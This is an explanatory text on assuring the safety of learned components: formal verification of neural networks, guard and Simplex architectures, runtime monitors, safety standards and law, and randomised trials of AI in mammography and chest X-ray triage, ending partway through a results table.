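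Suppose a tiny network sets the robot arm's speed from the distance d, in metres, between the arm and the nearest person. A speed of 1 is full speed:

- h₁ = max(0, d − 0.7)
- h₂ = max(0, d − 2.7)
- speed = 0.5 × h₁ − 0.5 × h₂

The arm stands still if the person is within 0.7 metres, and it reaches full speed at 2.7 metres. The engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.1 when the person is within one metre.

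The functions h₁ and h₂ are rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common building block of neural networks. Each is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once the solver has fixed every unit as on or off, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard methods solve quickly.

For any d up to one metre, d − 2.7 is negative, so h₂ is off and the solver can ignore it. If h₁ is also off, the speed is zero and there is no counterexample. If h₁ is on, the speed is 0.5 × (d − 0.7), which exceeds 0.1 when d is more than 0.9. The solver could return d = 1, where the speed is 0.15. The engineer can retrain the network or settle for a weaker claim, since the property holds for every distance up to 0.9 metres.

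Two units have four on-off combinations, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which no known method is fast in every case. The paper's solver avoids checking most of the combinations. It starts with trial values that may violate some of the network's equations and corrects these violations one by one, using an extension of the simplex method for linear problems. It splits a unit into on and off cases only when these corrections do not resolve its values. In the paper's experiments, many units never needed splitting.

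Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs and used the speeds and courses of two aircraft to advise whether to turn or carry on. The researchers proved, for example, that a network would always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away, and would never do so if it was close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single layer. The result was a milestone in 2017, but the networks were small and the system was a prototype.

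The networks have since become much larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered this annual contest. Eight had entered the 2025 edition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The test problems still include ACAS Xu, but others involve image classifiers, including VGG16, which has well over 100 million parameters, and vision transformers, which share the basic design of language models.

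The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on each layer's output for the whole input region. If the limits on the final output are within the safe set, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the tool divides the problem into smaller cases and calculates again. It runs on graphics processors and handles many kinds of network besides ReLU networks. The contest includes large networks, but tools may be unable to prove a given property of them. Each problem has a time limit, and a tool that runs out of time scores nothing. The image problems typically cover small changes to a single picture, a much narrower region than every scene a camera could record.

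### What a proof leaves out

The proof about the robot's speed concerns the number d. If the detector misses a crouching worker, d may be the distance to someone else five metres away, and the arm then moves at full speed even though the proven property still holds.

An engineer would like to prove that the detector never misses anyone, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels contain a person. The usual substitute is to prove local robustness, which means that changing each pixel of a given picture by up to a small amount never alters the network's answer. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can learn little about how the network performs in rain from its robustness to a change of 0.06 in pixel values. And if the network missed the worker in the original picture, the proof shows only that it also misses the worker in the slightly altered versions.

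ACAS Xu suited formal verification because its inputs were a few physical quantities. Engineers could define a dangerous encounter by distance and direction, so each range of inputs they checked corresponded to a real physical situation. Formal verification is therefore most convincing for controllers with a few measured inputs, and less convincing for systems that use camera images. Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs do not cover a sensor that fails to report the other aircraft, or a threshold for "close" that is too small.

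Solvers often reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so the installed network can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly. If its output satisfied the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result did not count against other tools.

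The tools can also be wrong. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they generally don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof might go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. For a safety case, it would be sensible to prove the property with a margin, use two independent tools, and test the installed network.

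### The non-interference argument

Low-risk uses of AI usually avoid most of this work because their owners rely on non-interference. The owner of a document-search tool then doesn't have to prove that its answers are correct. The argument rests on three premises:

- The tool has no technical route to the safety equipment. It cannot send commands to it, overload its network or take down a shared power supply.
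- The safety equipment doesn't use the tool's output.
- People carry out their own safety tasks as well as they did before the tool arrived.

Engineers can establish the first two premises by inspecting wiring, software and data flows. The third concerns behaviour, and it can become false even if the equipment does not change.

In an invented example, a forklift driver who looks over their shoulder misses one person in 1,000, and a camera that warns the driver of people behind the forklift misses one in 20. If the driver always looks as well, and the two fail independently, both miss only one person in 20,000. If the driver relies on the camera alone, it misses one person in 20, which is 50 times worse than the driver looking without a camera. The camera makes the forklift more dangerous once the driver skips about one look in 50.

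The owner originally argued that the camera was only an aid and the driver remained responsible. This is still in the manual, but the camera has taken over a safety function that nobody assured it to perform. The SMIRK case has the same weakness, because it relies on the driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

Managers can also create the dependence by cutting staff because searches have become faster, or by letting paper files go out of date. The old way of working may then no longer be available when the tool fails. To keep the non-interference argument valid, an owner would need evidence that people remain independent of the tool. They could observe how often drivers look, have staff practise working without the tool, and review the argument whenever staffing or procedures change. When people come to depend on the tool, the owner needs a full safety case for it, or a better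 safeguard.

### Standards and law

Conventional safety standards mostly deal with equipment that breaks or software that departs from its specification, but a learned component can cause harm while working exactly as built. Carmakers therefore combine ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, with ISO 21448, which covers functions that are inadequate even without a fault, such as a detector that cannot recognise a half-hidden pedestrian. Borg and colleagues observe that such standards specify what a safety case must contain only at a high level, and each company has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is enough.

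The equivalent in aviation is learning assurance, which means showing that the data, the training and the resulting model are fit for the intended function. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's first concept paper as usable guidance for systems that assist people. SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of the industry's technical standards, have been drafting a joint process standard for AI in aircraft and air-traffic equipment.

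| Document | Status | What developers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance on learning assurance | Second edition published in 2024, guidance only | Suitable data, a controlled training process and a model that performs well on new inputs within stated operating conditions |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Joint standard, still a draft in 2025 | A traceable process from system requirements through data and training to the installed model |
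| ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles | Published in 2024 as a specification, a step below a full international standard | AI safety requirements, suitable data, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, including during use |
| UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles | First published in 2020, third edition in 2023 | A complete safety case, with independent assessment and feedback from operation, but no fixed pass mark for performance |
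| ISO/IEC work on AI and functional safety | Technical report published in 2024, more detailed guidance in preparation | A method suited to the class of AI and to its closeness to a safety function |
| EU AI Act | Law in force, high-risk duties postponed | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, records of operation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

The first five documents are not laws, although a regulator or customer may require a company to follow one. A process standard requires developers to show that they did each step properly, while UL 4600 puts more weight on whether the overall argument is sound and leaves developers freer to choose their methods. Under either approach, someone still has to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

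The AI Act makes such duties legally binding for high-risk systems sold or used in the European Union. Providers must complete a conformity assessment before a system goes on the market, in some cases with an outside body. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For uses that the Act lists directly, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cars, aircraft and trains have their own EU rules, and lawmakers are to add similar requirements to them.

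For now, a supplier of such a component must follow the existing product and workplace rules but not the Act's high-risk duties. A tool that only searches documents would probably fall outside the listed infrastructure uses. Excluding it is reasonable if people check its output, so the exclusion, like the non-interference argument, depends on how people actually use the tool.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's criticisms

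In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two veterans of safety engineering, warn that AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public. They mainly criticize the safety frameworks for the most advanced general models. They argue that companies will also put such models into narrow applications, where ordinary errors can hurt people even without a malicious user.

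Their strongest evidence comes from aviation. They report that no modern aircraft accident resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, even though engineers rely mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing. All the failures they know of came from requirements that did not deal with the real hazards. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, more proofs that the flight-control software met its specification would not have helped, because the safety analysis had not dealt properly with the possibility that one faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down.

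This history supports careful hazard analysis, but it does not show that verification matters less for neural networks. Aircraft software has a good record because engineers can specify it precisely and check it thoroughly, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that both are difficult for learned systems. An AI component could therefore fail because a requirement is wrong, as aircraft software has, or because it does not meet its requirements, a kind of failure that aviation has largely eliminated.

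Bloomfield and Rushby also object to treating the model alone as the system. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the same program can be safe in one aircraft and dangerous in another. Tests of a model on its own reveal little about the operators, updates and surrounding equipment. In the corporate and national frameworks they examined, the two researchers found no mention of architectures that compensate for a weak component. Developers instead probed the model for bad behaviour and then adjusted the same model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse, and would rather put a simple, well-assured guard around the model.

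AMLAS, which predates this criticism, addresses part of it by starting from the hazards of the whole system and taking account of operators and other safeguards. But its safety case for the learned component explicitly assumes that the system's engineers have defined the safety requirements correctly. They have to justify that assumption elsewhere, and according to Bloomfield and Rushby, defining the requirements is where aircraft safety has most often failed. A developer could complete all six stages for the robot's detector and still leave workers exposed if the original analysis overlooked the maintenance hatch behind the arm.

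Supporters of "guaranteed safe" AI propose a formal safety specification, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this as an exception to the general neglect, but find that it covers only three of the eight steps in their own account of safety engineering. Hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall safety case are missing or left implicit.

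Lee and colleagues argue that developers of general models cannot specify everything in advance, because they discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and an outside supplier may change the model later. Their safety cases therefore compare the AI with the existing way of working and need updating as new test results arrive. Their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, where a mistake can waste money or treat a bidder unfairly. In a chemical plant, showing that the AI is no worse than the old process would require a reliable figure for how often that process failed, and the operator might discover a new failure mode only when it caused an accident.

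## Guards, monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers can accept a component they cannot fully verify if something simpler checks its output and can take over when necessary. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with two programs that sort a list. A programmer has proved the slow program correct but cannot do the same for the fast one. The computer runs the fast program first, inside a small verified routine that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. The routine then checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the list is out of order or arrives late, the slow program sorts it instead, so the result is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

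A controller's command is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only whether a simple, trusted controller could still keep the process safe after the command takes effect.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha's Simplex architecture has two controllers and a decision rule that determines which one is in charge. The high-performance controller may be a neural network and needs no proof of safety. The other controller only has to keep the system safe, even if slowly or wastefully, and is simple enough to verify. Engineers also verify the decision rule.

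A state can be acceptable now and still lead unavoidably to an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint, from recoverable states, which are the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no controller could stop it in time.

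The architecture repeats the same steps in every control cycle, typically many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the state of the system.
2. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
3. The decision rule predicts the state at the end of the cycle if the command goes ahead.
4. If that state is recoverable, the command goes to the equipment. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the simple controller has stabilised the system, the decision rule can hand control back.

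*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a minimum waiting time before the last step. Without this wait, the system could immediately return to the edge of the recoverable set, and the two controllers could alternate rapidly.

### Why the switch has to come early

Once the system has left the recoverable set, switching to the simple controller no longer guarantees safety. The decision rule therefore has to trigger the switch while the system is still inside the set, with some margin.

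Suppose a car is heading towards a wall and its simple controller only applies the brakes, which slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. At speed v, the stopping distance is v²/(2 × 8), so at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) the car needs 25 metres. But the decision rule runs only every 0.1 seconds. If it accepts a command from the learned controller to accelerate by 3 metres per second every second, the car will cover another 2.0 metres before the next check and will then need 25.8 metres to stop. The rule must therefore reject the command if the wall is closer than about 27.8 metres. Any delay in the brakes increases this distance.

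The result depends on the assumed braking. On a wet road where the car slows only half as quickly, it needs 50 metres to stop, and a rule based on 25 will intervene too late to prevent a crash. Engineers can prevent this by always assuming a wet road, but the simple controller will then intervene unnecessarily on dry roads. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce these unnecessary interventions. They calculate recoverable sets for different conditions in advance, and the decision rule combines the ones that apply at the moment. It can also choose among several simple controllers. They tested the design on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. The decision took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control cycle.

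Engineers can also correct the command instead of switching controllers. A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, while a blending design gradually mixes in the simple controller's commands as danger approaches. Hobbs and colleagues present filters as a remedy for the abrupt switching of Simplex, whereas Jäger and colleagues criticise filters for switching on and off rapidly near the boundary. They also warn that a filter may not finish its calculation within the cycle and that blended commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

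The Simplex guarantee covers only errors by the high-performance controller. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the plant loses its protection if an operating-system fault crashes the simple controller or the decision rule. Sha therefore asks for proof that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software, and that the simple software always runs on time and works despite every fault the engineers have assumed.

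### What a guard or monitor can check

The decision rule in Simplex checks the behaviour of the whole system. Other protective components check the AI's output, its input or its apparent uncertainty. Each check misses a different kind of error:

| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outputs | A limiter keeps a pump's speed within a fixed range | A speed within the range that is wrong for the situation |
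| Inputs | A monitor rejects an image much darker than the training images | An ordinary-looking image that the model misreads |
| The model's uncertainty | A monitor rejects an answer when several models disagree | An error that all the models make confidently |
| System behaviour | A decision rule checks whether a car can still stop | An obstacle that the sensors did not detect |

Output limits are the easiest to verify, because a limiter works the same way regardless of how the model produced a value. They can be enough for a pump or the valves at Yokkaichi, but they are of little use for a camera system, where "no pedestrian" is a normal output that is dangerous only when a pedestrian is present.

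Checks on system behaviour can give the strongest guarantees, but they need a reliable measurement of the state. If the neural network that steers the car also estimates its distance from the wall, one error can cause mistakes in both the controller and the decision rule. For systems that interpret images, engineers often have no conventional way to get the same information, so they look for signs that the network's output is unreliable.

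### A comparison of monitors for landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely enough. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

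The first monitor checked operating conditions. It used the aircraft's position and angle, which other sensors would supply in flight, to reject images taken outside a defined approach path. The second checked for unfamiliar inputs by measuring each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). It rejected images with values that were extreme compared with the training set. The third checked the model's behaviour. During training, the researchers recorded the network's internal values when its detections were correct, and the monitor rejected detections with values outside the recorded ranges. Other monitors of this kind use the network's confidence score or compare several networks, but the researchers did not test those.

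The figures below are percentages of all test images:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors caught mostly different errors, but together they caught only about half of the network's errors and rejected 41% of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% if the same share of images had been rejected at random. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors, not much better than its original error rate of 20.2%.

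Only the model-behaviour monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors. The network was wrong on 38% of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the operating-conditions monitor and 21% for the unfamiliar-input monitor. This comparison is a little unfair to the operating-conditions monitor. Nobody has shown that the network works outside the approach path, so the monitor is supposed to reject images from there even when the network is right. The unfamiliar-input monitor was also deliberately simple.

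The ranking changed when the researchers degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness. With the heaviest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The input monitor rejected every image, which is probably the right response to a broken camera. The model-behaviour monitor relied on the network's internal values, which the noise had also distorted, so it caught errors on only 4.7% of all images and missed errors on 76.9%. But with a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 38.6% of images, and the input monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of all images.

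Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems. Their experiment judged each image separately, whereas a real landing system would see a sequence and could tolerate a few rejected images. But a sequence may not help with the errors that the monitors miss, as in the case of the worker half hidden behind a pallet.

### Shared blind spots

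A guard can be much less effective if there are unsafe actions it cannot recognise. In an invented example, a controller proposes an unsafe action once per 1,000 hours, and the guard misses one in 100 of the unsafe actions it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, an unsafe action gets through once per 100,000 hours.

Now suppose the guard cannot recognise 5% of the unsafe actions, perhaps because they happen in fog that its camera cannot see through either. It misses all of those and one in 100 of the rest, which is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595 of the unsafe actions. One therefore gets through about every 16,800 hours, roughly six times as often as without the blind spot, and the blind spot accounts for 84% of those that get through.

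| Guard | One unsafe action gets through about every |
|---|---|
| Recognises every kind, misses 1 in 100 | 100,000 hours |
| Cannot recognise 5%, misses 1 in 100 of the rest | 16,800 hours |
| Cannot recognise 5%, misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | 19,600 hours |
| Cannot recognise 2.5%, misses 1 in 100 of the rest | 28,800 hours |

Making the guard ten times better at what it already recognises barely helps, while halving its blind spot helps much more. A second camera of the same type would help little in fog, but a radar might help more because it works on a different physical principle. This is why HSE advises using different technologies in different protective systems.

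The average can also hide when the danger occurs. If fog is present 1% of the time and accounts for the whole blind spot, an unsafe action gets through once every 200 hours in fog. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose estimating a component's failure rate separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day. The evidence can come from a component that runs without controlling anything, or from one that a guard keeps within safe limits. When they applied the method to a detector of people and vehicles in road images, they found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden.

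The method works only if the people keeping the record include the condition that matters. They also need a way to identify the component's errors without relying on the guard. Otherwise they will count every error the guard misses as a success. Test results can mislead in the same way if engineers test the guard only with faults they expect it to recognise. Adelard lists how much monitors and guards can reduce risk as one of the questions that still need research.

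Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guarantee from this kind of architecture holds for any main controller, so engineers need not repeat the proof when they retrain it. That is true if the guard checks every command against a correct measurement of the state. If the guard misses some kinds of error, retraining can change how often the main controller makes them. Hobbs and colleagues also say that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with this protection.

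### A guard that uses the learned system's output

Safety engineers normally forbid a guard from using the outputs of the learned system it guards. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) look for exceptions. They start from Perception Simplex, an earlier design for driverless cars in which a conventional program checks for obstacles that the car's neural network has missed. The program uses data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the car brakes to a halt if the program finds a missed obstacle in the way. Engineers can prove that the program will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. This guarantee determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

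The program cannot detect lane markings, so the car also brakes for obstacles beside its lane. Synergistic Simplex lets the program use the neural network's lane detection. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues simulated a car whose network had missed an obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The car completed one run in ten with the older design and seven in ten with Synergistic Simplex, and never collided with either. When the missed obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time without a guard and stopped with either design.

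The safety program can also send information about the obstacle back to the learned planner, so it can replan before the brakes come on. In a separate simulation, this allowed the car to complete 29 of 39 runs. The researchers have not yet tested both directions of communication in one driving system.

Their guarantee against missed obstacles holds under these conditions:

- The safety program never approves an unsafe action.
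- The car starts in a state from which it can brake safely, and braking keeps it in such states.
- The sensors work, and obstacles stand still or move away from the car.
- The lane detection is correct.
- The safety program uses only learned outputs that are independent of obstacle detection, so neither function feeds information to the other.

The last condition rules out, for example, a learned step that cleans up the sensor data before the network looks for obstacles. If that step erased a pedestrian and the safety program used its output, both the network and the safety program could miss the pedestrian.

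This kind of independence is limited because lane detection and obstacle detection can use the same sensors, so low sun might make both fail at once. The paper gives formulas for the probability of an accident when both fail. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 10% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one 80% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety program half the time. The probability is then 82% without a guard, 10% with Perception Simplex and 46% with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and note that the older design did not guarantee safety in this case either. But the risk is marginal only if the two functions rarely fail together, and a simulation with clear weather and deliberately inserted faults cannot show how often they do.

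### False alarms and needless shutdowns

Unsafe actions are rare, so even a very accurate guard can produce mostly false alarms. If it checks ten times a second and is wrong once in a million checks, it will raise 36 false alarms in 1,000 hours. The controller in the earlier example would propose only one unsafe action in that time.

Adelard warns that frequent false alarms put stress on operators and other plant systems and undermine confidence in the AI. They can also lead people to remove the protection. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighter jets that rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

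The developers therefore ranked the system's requirements in an unusual order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to avoid a crash, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. The system does not intervene during landing or refuelling, or when equipment it depends on has failed, and pilots can turn it off.

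An off switch can improve acceptance, but the safety case must account for the time when the guard is off. If the guard that recognises every unsafe action is off 10% of the time, an unsafe action gets through about every 9,200 hours instead of every 100,000. How readily a guard should intervene depends on the consequences of an intervention. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which can reopen much more readily because a false alarm only makes somebody wait or take the stairs.

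### Processes that cannot simply stop

Many guards rely on a safe state, such as a robot arm standing still or a chemical reactor with its feed shut off. An aircraft in flight cannot stop in this way. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a simple fallback controller could instead fly the aircraft in a circle clear of obstacles, or move a spacecraft into an orbit that keeps it away from others. The fallback then has to keep working until somebody can solve the problem, which for an aircraft must happen before the fuel runs out.

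The Boeing 777 has a more capable fallback. According to Sha, its normal flight-control software is new and complex, while its secondary software uses control laws that had been in service on the 747 for more than 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary software can handle, so the fallback can continue the flight, with less refined control.

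A learned component is hardest to protect when no conventional system can do its job, even poorly. If a monitor rejects a runway detector's output three miles from the airport, the crew can break off the approach. In the last seconds before touchdown they may have fewer choices, so wrongly rejecting the output can be dangerous. The owner also has to show that the fallback works in the conditions that make the monitor reject images. For example, if the fallback is a pilot who needs to see the runway, it will work poorly in fog.

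### When a person can count as a guard

A human supervisor can serve as the simple controller if they can notice the error and have the time and means to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe a near-accident in 2016 in which the supervisor lacked the means. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and his F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and told him three times over the radio to recover. The instructor could not control the student's aircraft, but Auto GCAS could, and it pulled the aircraft up.

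Even with direct control, a person provides only modest protection. At HSE's typical rate of one failure in ten, a supervisor of the controller in the earlier example would let one unsafe action through every 10,000 hours. If 30% of the unsafe actions look perfectly reasonable on the screen, one would get through about every 2,700 hours. Because of such plausible errors, Adelard warns against assuming that an operator will intervene.

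The supervisor also needs information that does not come from the AI. A plant operator who sees only the AI's summary of the sensor readings has the same blind spots as the AI, but an ordinary thermometer may reveal what the AI missed. Owners can test how well operators catch errors by inserting known ones during ordinary shifts on a simulator and counting how many they catch in time. The test should include plausible errors and long uneventful periods, because a short test with obvious errors may not reveal automation bias, which researchers have also measured in experiments with doctors.

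## Controlled trials of AI added to clinical work

Verification can show how often a neural network finds tumours in a set of stored images. A controlled trial compares patients whose doctors use the network with patients whose doctors do not, so its result also depends on doctors' mistakes, unread alerts and waits for the next test.

### Why randomise, and why accuracy is not enough

Hospitals that introduce AI often change other things at the same time. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a site in Scotland where patients with lung cancer started treatment after an average of 51 days with AI, down from 58 days without it. But the site had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a navigator to guide patients through the process, so the comparison can't show how much of the seven-day reduction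 was due to AI.

A randomised trial uses chance to decide which patients get the AI. The two groups therefore tend to be alike in age, illness, staffing and season, and in ways nobody recorded. They can still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be, and the likely difference shrinks as the trial grows.

An accurate model can still have little effect on patients' outcomes. In an invented example, 100 patients on a hospital's wards develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an AI alert flags 80 of them. Staff already suspect sepsis in 50 of the 80, but not in the other 30. A nurse sees the alert in time for 20 of those 30, a doctor changes the treatment of ten, and the earlier treatment saves one. The model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, is 80%, but it changes the outcome for 1% of the patients. This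 hospital would gain more from nurses seeing every alert than from a model that detects every case.

### How the MASAI trial worked

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. In Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software decided which scans needed a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain that the software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10:

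- If the score was below 10, one radiologist read the images.
- If the score was 10, two radiologists read them.
- If the examination was among the riskiest 1% or so, two radiologists read it, with instructions to call the woman back for tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only after reading the images themselves.

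Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomised 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden. After staff had taken the images, a computer assigned 53,052 women to AI-supported reading and 52,882 to ordinary double reading. Neither the women nor those staff knew the assignments. The radiologists knew them because they used the software for only one group. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so that those enthusiastic about AI could not choose the AI group.

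The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which were read in the usual way instead. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group, so the trial measured the process as a hospital would run it, including software failures. They excluded 19 women from the final analysis for reasons such as an incomplete examination.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
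| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | Does the process still find cancers with fewer human readers? |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 | Does it send more healthy women for needless tests? |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Does it miss more cancers that appear between screenings? |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | How much human checking has it removed? |
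| Meetings to settle difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 | Has the saved work reappeared elsewhere? |

### What MASAI shows about safety

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group because more than nine in ten of the women had a single reader. They found 29% more cancers (plausible range 9% to 51%) and called back almost the same number of healthy women, even though a single reader could have missed cancers.

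Finding more cancers is not always better for patients, because some would never have caused symptoms and treating them does harm without benefit. Doctors call the detection of such cancers overdiagnosis. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, meaning that they had grown into the surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, a type often linked to overdiagnosis, did not increase. But among the invasive cancers, those of the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100, and such tumours tend to grow slowly.

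To find out what each process had missed, the researchers followed the women for at least two years and counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

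MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new process was not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. The margin was 20%, so the top of the plausible range for the ratio of the new interval cancer rate to the old one had to be below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading narrowly met this limit, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

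Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, was significantly higher with AI (80.5% compared with 73.8%). The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the improvement comes mainly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening and less from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when some would have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, but they still raise the measured sensitivity.

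In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the size and type of the extra tumours as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is plausible, but only longer follow-up could confirm it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

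The result also depends on how the radiologists treated the software's output. They called back only 39% of the women the software ranked in the riskiest 1%, even though their instructions favoured doing so. Calling back every woman with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the number of recalls.

In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's score was high enough, radiologists discussed the scan even if neither reader had found it suspicious. This design keeps the human readers independent of the AI, as safety engineers want layers of protection to be, but it does not reduce their workload. In MASAI, Hernström's team deliberately gave up some of that independence so that the scores would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk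 scans and more alert on high-risk ones.

### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

The LungIMPACT trial tested triage software called qXR at five English hospital trusts. The software analysed chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted the radiology department to abnormal scans so that staff could report them first. On the other days, staff could see its findings only when they reached the scan in the usual order. Woznitza and colleagues analysed 93,326 X-rays taken between July 2023 and December 2024.

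| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
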